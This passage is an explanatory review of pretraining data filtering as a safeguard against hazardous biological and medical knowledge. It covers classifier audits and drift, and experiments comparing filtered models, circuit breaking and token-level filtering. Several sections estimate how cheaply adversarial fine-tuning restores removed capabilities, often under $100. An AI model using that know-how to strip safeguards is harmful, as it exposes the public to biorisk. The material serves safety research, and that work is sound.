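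Stranisci and colleagues also used three guardrail models to check 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Companies use these classifiers to screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the sentences as unsafe. Many of these sentences were about things the filters weren't designed to catch. More than two thirds of those flagged by Meta's Llama Guard, for example, concerned privacy or intellectual property. But one guardrail flagged 2,948 sentences as abusive or demeaning, which three of the filters target. Some of these apparent misses must be the guardrail's mistakes, since the students would also have kept 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. Automated audits are therefore more useful for finding possible misses than for counting them, and experts still have to read the flagged text.

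Auditors can also concentrate on documents likely to be misses, such as those that score just below the threshold or contain exactly one blocklist term. *MONET* (2026), a collection of images for training image generators, describes another targeted check. After filtering out sexual images, its creators took a few known examples, had a model find the 100 most similar images left in the dataset, inspected them by hand, and found nothing harmful. The same method would work on text and takes very little labor. But it gives no upper bound on the total number of misses and can't find hazards unlike those the auditor already knows, so auditors also need a random sample, even a small one.

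### How labels go out of date

Classifier drift is the loss of accuracy when the text, or the definition of hazard, moves away from what the classifier learned. Before 2020, a page that mentioned coronaviruses was probably about virology or medicine, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the word began to appear in writing about almost anything. O'Brien and colleagues allowed for this by prompting Llama to leave out pandemic terms that had become common, but their filter still removed a news report on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a canceled basketball tournament. Discoveries can also cause a filter to miss hazardous text, because an existing blocklist won't contain the names of new techniques.

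Toxicity classifiers have been tested for drift over time. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose by 1.2 percentage points. If toxic comments made up half of both test sets, as they did of the later one, recall fell from about 87% to 85%. The loss was small, but the usual warning signs did not reveal it. The share of comments the classifier flagged hardly changed, and a general measure of vocabulary change stayed well below its alarm level. The kind of toxicity had changed, with more attacks on people's identity. A developer who monitors only how much text a hazard filter removes could miss a similar shift.

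How researchers collect the training examples also seems to matter. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared how classifiers performed on a random part of a dataset and on its most recent part. The performance gap was larger for datasets that covered more years and for those gathered by keyword search, especially with keywords tied to particular events. Hazard classifiers trained on pages selected by a blocklist may have the same problem. But a new web corpus consists largely of old pages, so drift over time should affect pretraining filters more slowly than it affects the moderation of new comments.

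Accuracy can fall more when a classifier is applied to a different kind of text. Xin and colleagues trained another classifier on one set of toxic comments and chose a threshold intended to give 85% recall. Recall was 71% on a different dataset, for which people had written hate speech that would be hard for classifiers to detect. This is a harsh test, closer to deliberate evasion (covered in a later section) than to ordinary change.

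Language may affect accuracy less than expected, at least for a service built to handle several languages. *SITO* found recall at least as high in Ukrainian, and in text mixing Ukrainian with other languages, as in English. Format made more difference, as recall fell from 92.7% on single messages to 87.7% on conversations, and the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. A filter built for one language is more likely to mislabel text in others. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only on English, and suspect that this explains some of its false alarms on translation exercises. It would probably also miss most hazardous pages in Chinese or Russian, since these would rarely contain two English terms from the blocklist.

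The same biology filter also removed a programmer's question about how to make software hard to reverse-engineer, and most of what it removed from a collection of programming and technical questions seems to have been harmless. This problem would be harder to solve for a filter aimed at cyberattacks, because much of the relevant text is code and the same program can be used to test a network or to break into it.

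The mix of text also changes during training. Developers often finish pretraining on a mix with more scientific papers, questions and instructions. With ModernBERT's threshold at 0.5, O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the last. If those shares reflect how common hazardous text was, the last phase would contain about twice as many hazardous documents the filter missed per million, even at the same recall. The flagged share can also fall, depending on the subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter to remove discussion of AI systems, and the filter flagged 9.3% of the main corpus but 7.9% of the later mix.

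Developers also train models on text written by other language models, and there is little evidence on how well hazard classifiers handle it. The failure of Chen and colleagues' two-step filter shows that accuracy on synthetic text may not carry over to web pages, and accuracy on web pages may not carry over to synthetic text either. For example, a model that rewrites a technical paper as a friendly dialogue could remove the vocabulary a filter relies on while keeping the facts. Including rewritten papers in the training set, as O'Brien and colleagues did, may help, but theirs all came from one family of models and a few prompts.

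Labels can also become wrong while the text stays the same, if the developer changes its definition of hazardous. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two guardrails whose makers used similar lists of harms agreed fairly well on the same sentences, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard, which follows Meta's own usage policy, agreed with those two at only 0.34 and 0.30. Some of that gap may come from differences in ability rather than definitions, but many old labels will probably be wrong under a new policy.

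The labeler may also be much weaker than the model in training. In Minder and colleagues' audit, Opus regraded the small classifier's output and overturned nearly all of the most serious labels. Those errors were false alarms, which only reduce the amount of training data. Misses by a weak labeler could be more serious, because a capable model may be able to combine facts from several documents that would each reasonably pass when graded alone. The audit covered only documents graded 3 or higher, so it provides no evidence about misses.

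### Repairing a classifier

The obvious remedy is to label some of the new text and train the classifier on it. Xin and colleagues did this with 800 examples, chosen mostly from toxic comments that the classifier was likely to miss, harmless ones it was likely to flag, and borderline cases. They updated only a small set of added parameters, which takes little computation. On the difficult dataset, recall rose from 71% to 85%. When they used 800 randomly chosen examples instead, half of them toxic, it rose to 82%.

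The higher recall is encouraging, but some of the gain may come from flagging more text, which a developer could do without retraining. The researchers also chose a new threshold for each updated classifier, using labeled comments from the new dataset and aiming for 85% recall. Overall accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%, and the F1 score, averaged over toxic and harmless comments, barely changed. It is also unclear whether carefully chosen examples work better than random ones. In the published results, the random update has lower recall, yet the toxic comments it misses make up a smaller share of all comments. This is impossible if both updates were tested on the same mix of toxic and harmless text.

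The natural time for a language model developer to make this repair is when a new corpus or training stage is ready. Experts would label a new random sample from each major source and language. The developer would use part of it to reset the threshold and keep the rest for testing.

Finding the examples to learn from is harder. About half of the comments in Xin and colleagues' data were toxic, so they had plenty of misses to choose from. Their recipe reserved 280 of its 800 examples for toxic comments that the classifier was likely to miss. If one in every 10,000 documents that a hazard filter passes is hazardous, experts would have to read about 2.8 million randomly chosen passed documents to find 280 misses. A developer would instead have to search for documents similar to known misses or have specialists write new examples. The repaired classifier would then be most reliable on the kinds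 of hazard that someone had already thought to look for.

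## What does removing every flagged document achieve?

The most direct way to measure how a filter's errors affect what a model learns is to train the same model with and without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, when other openly documented experiments of this kind used models under 2 billion. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of web text and 50 billion of the richer mix used in the last phase. After this training, the unfiltered model scored above 50% on the biology part of WMDP, so there was some knowledge for the filters to prevent. The researchers did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

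The researchers compared two main filters. The strong filter removed every document with two or more blocklist terms in both phases. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the last phase the ModernBERT classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned nearly half of them to the training data. They also trained models with the two remaining combinations.

| Filter in main phase, then last phase | WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
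|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist, blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, two-stage (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage, two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage, blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing gives 25% in both WMDP columns. On the multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model beat chance by 18 points, and the two main filters cut that margin roughly in half. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model beat chance by 11 points, and every filter removed almost all of that margin.

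Multiple choice probably overstates a model's knowledge of the hazardous topics, because the model can use general biology to rule out some of the four answers. Even the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone seem to require some biology, since the unfiltered model scored 73% on them, the weakly filtered model 57% and the strongly filtered model 49%.

Filtering might also have removed so many biology quizzes that the models were unfamiliar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening them with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on WMDP and the gap between them stayed the same, so missing knowledge better explains the gap.

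OpenAI had less success with a milder measure, reducing the amount of biology text in pretraining for its open-weight model gpt-oss. It had not done this in the same way for an earlier model, o4-mini. The two models perform about equally on general tests of science and mathematics, so OpenAI expected o4-mini to do better in biology. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its other abilities. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is much less controlled than O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Still, it suggests that reducing the amount of text on a subject may achieve little if enough of it remains in the training data.

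### What the extra removals bought

Removing more documents with the strong filter in the last phase did not clearly reduce hazardous knowledge. The strongly filtered model scored 1.4 points higher than the weakly filtered one on the multiple-choice questions and 2.3 points lower on the test where it rated each answer separately. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, given 868 questions in one test and 1,076 in the other, so the table doesn't show that any of the four filters worked better than another.

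The strong filter may have reduced some general ability. The model trained with it scored 1.6 points lower on MMLU than the weak filter's model, and MMLU has enough questions that sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The weak filter also had an advantage because O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text it removed with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific writing up. The difference in the last column is harder to trust. Most of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage, and O'Brien and colleagues give two different LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1% and 51.9%. They also trained only one model for each filter.

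This is encouraging for a developer deciding how much to spend on labeling. The classifier must have returned some hazardous documents along with the harmless ones, yet the model trained on them did no worse on the safety tests. It is still unclear how far the removals could shrink before the scores rose. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model using the looser threshold of 0.5, which could help answer this, but they left it out of their table of results.

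### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues compared how well filtering and circuit breaking withstood adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore a removed capability. Circuit breaking is a safeguard that developers apply after pretraining. It trains the model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. One version also trains the model to withstand simulated interference with its internal state.

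Before any retraining, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more, and filtering did better when models rated answers separately. Each resisted some kinds of manipulative prompts better than the other.

The researchers then trained the models on two passes through WMDP's collection of hazardous papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies they list ran for 3,000 steps, and existing safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. The filtered models learned from the papers but still scored well below the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering resists more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards applied afterwards.

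The difference between the methods was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with plausible errors, then added the rewritten papers to the last phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but it was not convincingly better than filtering alone and often raised the scores. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers still resembled real biology enough to help the models exploit patterns in the questions.

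This durability seems to be specific to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and other harmful text from its training data. Compared with an unfiltered version, it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better and was easier to manipulate with prompts full of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

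### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers in the hazardous collection. The closed-book version gave the models only the question, while the open-book version also gave them the abstract, which contained the answer.

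The filtered models did well on the open-book test, but circuit breaking interfered with models' use of the abstracts, so adding it to filtering addressed a weakness of filtering alone. The combination also resisted some manipulative prompts better than either method alone. But none of the defenses held against fine-tuning combined with access to the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper could just read it, in which case the model adds little. This defense is reasonable for a model that answers one question at a time. It is weaker for a system that can search for papers, read dozens of them and work out how they apply to a particular problem, because that would help someone who could not have understood the papers. Filtering out biology documents leaves a model's ability to reason about a text largely intact, since the model learns that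 ability from the whole corpus.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can make use of this limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a filtered model, then connect the model to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users. The same model would then serve vaccine researchers and the general public without storing the sensitive knowledge in its parameters.

### An experiment with nearly perfect labels

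A disappointing result from filtering web text could mean that the labels were poor or that even good labels achieve little. Protein databases make it easier to tell these explanations apart because they record which organism each protein comes from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used these records to remove viral proteins from the training data of models that process sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They needed no classifier and only a few corrections by hand.

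A protein language model learns by filling in hidden amino acids. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of an established design, ESM-2, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They defined progressively broader sets of proteins to exclude, each containing all the narrower ones.

| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of the corpus |
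|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

They also defined two narrower groups for testing: viruses on official biosecurity control lists, and influenza A. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they had the resources to train only an unfiltered version and versions with the two broadest filters.

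The researchers measured loss on held-out proteins and two more practical skills. In mutation-effect prediction, the model ranks mutations by how much they should affect a protein. The score is the rank correlation between this ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In contact prediction, the researchers use the model's internal state to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the chain folds.

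The damage to the models' performance on viral proteins grew with every increase in size.

| Parameters | Added loss on viral proteins, all viruses removed | Further loss if similar proteins are removed too | Change in mutation-effect correlation, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
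| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

An added loss of 0.173 means the model typically assigns about 16% less probability to the correct amino acid. The changes in mutation-effect prediction are statistically clear only for the two largest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters. Removing all viruses never changed the loss on non-viral proteins by more than 0.008, and the larger models became slightly better at predicting contacts in those proteins.

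The gap widens with model size mainly because the unfiltered models improve quickly on viruses as they get larger. Between the smallest and largest models, the unfiltered version gained 0.196 in correlation on viral mutations, while the version trained without viruses gained 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two gained almost exactly the same amount. Longer training also widened the gap. Maiwald and colleagues stopped after less than a third of the training steps used for the original ESM-2, so their results may understate the effect.

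### Damage concentrated in one family

These averages combine very different results for different virus families. Among the families with enough test sequences to compare, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the added loss in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses. Picornaviridae contributed the next most, at under 7%. Retroviridae was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation-effect prediction got worse. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018.

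Filtering was less effective for the most worrying viruses. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing all viruses added 0.361 to the loss on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on biosecurity control lists. The increase was 0.070 for viruses on the lists and 0.008 for influenza A. The unfiltered models were especially good at Retroviridae, and more generally, filtering hurt the largest models most on the families they would otherwise have predicted best. It can't do much to a model's predictions for a virus if they would have been mediocre anyway. But a developer who reported only the average increase in loss would mislead readers about how well the filter covers dangerous pathogens.

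Broader removal brought diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. Most of the benefit therefore came from correctly labeling a small core of proteins, which agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of strong and weak filters. However, proteins similar to the viral ones mattered more in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, removing them as well increased the effect of removing viral proteins by half.

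When Maiwald and colleagues removed documents about only some virus families, the model got worse mainly on those families and stayed about as good on the others. This helps a developer who wants to keep useful virology, but the model will probably also keep its knowledge of any dangerous family missing from the labels.

### What it costs to put the viruses back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size.

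Undoing the filter cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Restoring its loss on viral proteins took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 GPU, which comes to $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring mutation-effect prediction took less time and cost roughly $16 to $23 at the same rate. Pretraining the model would cost about $19,000 by the same calculation, so undoing the filter cost less than 0.5% as much.

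The compute required rose with model size, from at most 0.44 exaFLOPs for the 150-million-parameter model to between 4.1 and 4.6 for the 650-million-parameter model. Larger models learned faster from each batch of viral proteins, but they had further to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become an obstacle for much larger models. That is plausible, but a hundredfold increase would bring the cost to only several thousand dollars.

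The recovery was nearly complete. A few measurements stayed below the unfiltered model's, and loss on non-viral proteins rose slightly. But when the researchers trained the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models further on laboratory data, the two performed almost equally on viral proteins.

An attacker may not need viral data to restore part of the ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered model on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead, so the filter still had an effect. O'Brien and colleagues' harmless fine-tuning restored nothing, but it used general encyclopedia text. Retraining on legitimate biology could have had a larger effect.

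Training only one model of each kind limits how far the results generalize, as does ESM-2's relative weakness on viral proteins to begin with. The researchers also didn't measure how much any of these models would help someone create a dangerous virus. Their recovery costs exclude the work of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

### Evo 2 and ESM3

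Developers have already released biological models with this kind of safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The training data for ESM3-open, the open version of the protein model ESM3, excluded a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, its developers found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but had little effect on its performance on other proteins.

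Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. It is therefore hard to say how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

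In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), Boyi Wei, Zora Che and colleagues fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to Evo 2's internal state without changing the model. The probe predicted the effects of viral mutations, and how virulent viruses were, about as well as a model trained without Evo 2's data filtering. Evo 2 had apparently learned features from other organisms that also apply to viruses. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, and in some cases it quickly recovered excluded knowledge, for instance by generalizing from one species of virus to others in the same genus.

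This problem may be smaller for dangerous knowledge in ordinary text. Viral and cellular proteins follow the same chemistry, so a model can learn something about one from the other. The particular conditions under which a laboratory procedure works are harder to infer from general biology. But a more capable model can probably infer more of them, and O'Brien and colleagues' models were too weak to show how capable a model would have to be before this began to matter.

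### Durable compared with what?

This evidence can be read as showing either that filtering is far more durable than the alternatives or that it is still inexpensive to undo in absolute terms. Stephen Casper said in the University of Oxford's August 2025 announcement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." In their paper, which Casper co-led, O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious and concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

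Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They calculate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs would take about 10 hours on an H200 GPU, or $50 at $5 an hour. The rule of thumb for training compute gives a similar time. The run would need 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take 10 hours at the efficiency they assume.

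But the estimated $50 would buy only a partial recovery, because O'Brien and colleagues' models still performed well below the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens. A full recovery would take more computing and perhaps more papers, though even ten times as much computing would cost only $500.

Filtering's tenfold advantage over other methods is also uncertain. Shilov and colleagues found that strict filtering had about a sevenfold advantage over unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the removal of medical documents took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing unlearning, although masking individual words was much harder to undo.

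In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) obtained a much lower absolute figure. They removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on the rest. 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as 16 papers from the WMDP collection, brought the model's loss on medical papers back to the unfiltered model's level.

Much of the difference from O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens probably comes from what the researchers measured. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but it has to learn specific findings to answer questions about them. Measuring recovery by loss may therefore overestimate how quickly a filtered model becomes dangerous. The models also differed in size and training, so their token counts are not directly comparable.

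Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model against some of the medical text they had removed. At regular intervals during pretraining, they made one update that made the model worse at predicting that text. Undoing this took 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. Applying an unlearning method to the filtered model after pretraining took only about 50% more tokens to undo than filtering alone. The new method made the model slightly worse at biology than filtering did, and 2.1 million tokens is still only a few hundred papers. But the result suggests that labels could be more useful to a developer who trains against the hazardous text as well as removing it.

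### Whom a filter stops

The estimate of under $100 assumes, as Maiwald and colleagues state, that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They add that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. For large models trained on text, these two obstacles are likely to matter more than the price of GPUs.

O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main bottleneck may be good data. They suggest, speculatively, that collecting something comparable to WMDP might require tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, based on what WMDP cost. The papers in that collection came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so most of the expense was in choosing them and writing the questions. Truly dangerous material would be harder to collect because much of it is unpublished or scattered. Someone with the expertise to recognize and assemble it would also need the model's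 help less.

A filter is therefore most useful against people who have neither the data nor the skill. It is less of an obstacle in biological models, because an attacker can get viral sequences from public databases.

Better AI tools are weakening the skill barrier too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that excluding data slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them, and that language models can now help people remove such safeguards from biological models. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, goes further and argues that if an assistant can do the engineering, a safeguard can only make the attack more expensive.

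If one capable person restores the missing knowledge and publishes the retrained model, people with no technical skill can download it. Modified text models without safeguards are already widespread, according to the University of Oxford announcement. Even if the developer of an open-weight model is mainly worried about unskilled users, it therefore has to consider the most capable person who might be willing to share a retrained copy.

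A company that keeps its weights private faces an easier problem because outsiders can't freely retrain the model. The ease of retraining matters mainly if someone steals the weights or the company offers fine-tuning as a service. A filtered model can still use hazardous text supplied in a prompt, but the company can monitor prompts for it. Filtering then serves as a backup against jailbreaks that get past the company's other safeguards.

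## Does it help to label words instead of whole documents?

A filter that removes whole documents discards the harmless sentences in every page it flags and keeps any hazardous sentences in the pages it passes. Rathi and Radford measured how often pages mix medical and other text in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only about half of the tokens in those pages were medical. Their token classifier found at least one medical token in 77% of all pages, so at least 59% of pages contained some apparently medical text and still passed the document filter.

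Models can learn from fragments of a subject scattered through documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore tried to remove medicine from the training data token by token while keeping biology, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their definition of medicine, based largely on the exams they would use for testing, included virology and neurology but left out psychiatry and public health.

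### How a token gets its label

Labeled tokens are harder to obtain than labeled documents. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting a language model's internal state. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognizable subjects. In the autoencoder Rathi and Radford used, one feature responds to health information in general and another to research on a particular drug.

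The researchers used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responded to, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. They dropped features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They labeled a token medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above their average). They then extended the label to neighboring tokens on which any medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This step labels whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

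Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken more compute than training their largest model, so Rathi and Radford trained a smaller classifier on labels produced with Gemma for 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from 128,000 documents. The classifier has to use context on both sides of a word, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software. They therefore trained two small language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left. They combined the two models' internal representations of each token and fitted a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the values in the combined representation.

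The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on held-out web pages when its two models had 224 million parameters each. A probe on ModernBERT-Large, the model behind O'Brien and colleagues' filter, scored 0.812. The classifier still scored 0.880 with two 61-million-parameter models, which together have less than a third as many parameters as ModernBERT-Large.

By the n ÷ 3N rule, labeling with the larger pair adds about 8% to the compute for training a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but only 0.15% for a 100-billion-parameter one. Training the pair itself took roughly 12% as much compute as training the largest model. A blocklist could save little labeling in this experiment, because most pages contain some medical tokens. It could save much more for a rare subject like weapons-related biology.

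### Masking and placeholders

Suppose the classifier flags "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". A model trained with masking still reads the flagged words when it learns to predict "before lunch", so it can learn something about how medical words relate to the text around them. A model trained with placeholders can't learn this, because placeholders replace the flagged words and the model has to predict "before lunch" from a sentence with a gap.

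*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) shows how much a token can matter as context. Researchers corrupted some of the training text, then masked the corrupted tokens. Masking undid none of the damage in either of two models, because the models still read the corrupted tokens when predicting later ones. The experiment used noise, not hazardous knowledge, but it helps explain why Rathi and Radford found placeholders more effective than masking.

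### What the models lost

To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at thresholds that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology. A developer could therefore remove as much of a model's medical knowledge with less damage to its knowledge of biology.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 for placeholders and about 30 for document filtering. These figures are easier to interpret as model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters.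 The model trained on filtered documents did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the 30-fold one. The smallest unfiltered model in the main series, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute, so estimating a 7,000-fold slowdown seems to require extrapolating the curve well below the smallest model's compute. Some of the extra loss may also come from unfamiliar vocabulary, since placeholders leave few medical terms in the training data.

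The exam results support the ranking, though the difference is smaller. After practice on 122,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, all the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. On US licensing questions and the medical part of MMLU, the token-filtered models did somewhat worse than the document-filtered one. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

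The effect was clearer on open-ended questions. Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 to 20, while document filtering reduced it less. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with document filtering named food poisoning along with some wrong causes. The model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant a low temperature.

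### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that confidently invents answers about a dangerous subject may be less useful to an attacker, but most developers would prefer it to refuse. The problems with toxicity filters suggested that filtering could make it harder to get a model to refuse.

Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering generalized poorly from this training, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

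Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to distinguish words it has learned from words it hasn't. This is easier than recognizing toxicity, which often consists of familiar words used in a hostile way. In a further test that fits this explanation, small models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but would struggle to make it refuse only the most dangerous parts.

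### A second team's results

Glarou and Jaggi's study of suppression during pretraining included token filtering with placeholders as a comparison. They also removed medical content from FineWeb-Edu, but built their own classifiers. The table shows how much each filter raised loss on the correct answers to exam questions, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and how many tokens of medical papers it took to undo the filter.

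| Parameters | Filter | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions | Tokens to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Documents | 1.39 | 0.49 | 130,000 |
| | Tokens | 2.39 | 0.80 | 160,000 |
| 521 million | Documents | 1.37 | 0.40 | 120,000 |
| | Tokens | 2.61 | 0.72 | 180,000 |
| 1.03 billion | Documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| | Tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |

Token filtering again removed much more medical knowledge than document filtering, and its advantage grew with model size. But it also removed more biology knowledge, in almost the same proportion. At 1.03 billion parameters, each unit of added biology loss came with 3.0 units of added medical loss under token filtering and 2.9 under document filtering. These results don't confirm that token filtering spares neighboring subjects.

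They don't refute it either. Glarou and Jaggi tested only one document threshold, and a stricter one might have damaged biology disproportionately before it removed as much medicine. The biology score also comes from only 454 questions. Rathi and Radford compared many thresholds, which suits this question better, though they measured loss on research papers instead of exam answers.

The two teams' results differ more on how hard the filters are to undo. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing placeholders took about nine times as much retraining as undoing document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, it took 2.2 times as much. Model size may explain some of the gap, since Glarou and Jaggi's ratio rose from 1.3 in their smallest model. Their document filter was also stricter than Rathi and Radford's, which made it a stronger baseline.

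Both teams counted a model as recovered when its loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's. Glarou and Jaggi's results on exam questions suggest that this measure makes recovery look too easy. When their 521-million-parameter models reached that point, the added loss on medical questions was still 1.54 after document filtering and 2.34 after token filtering, close to its level before retraining.

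Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less retraining as a share of their original training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with size in their protein models. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more original training data, which lowers the share for a given amount of retraining, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount.

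### How much label errors matter

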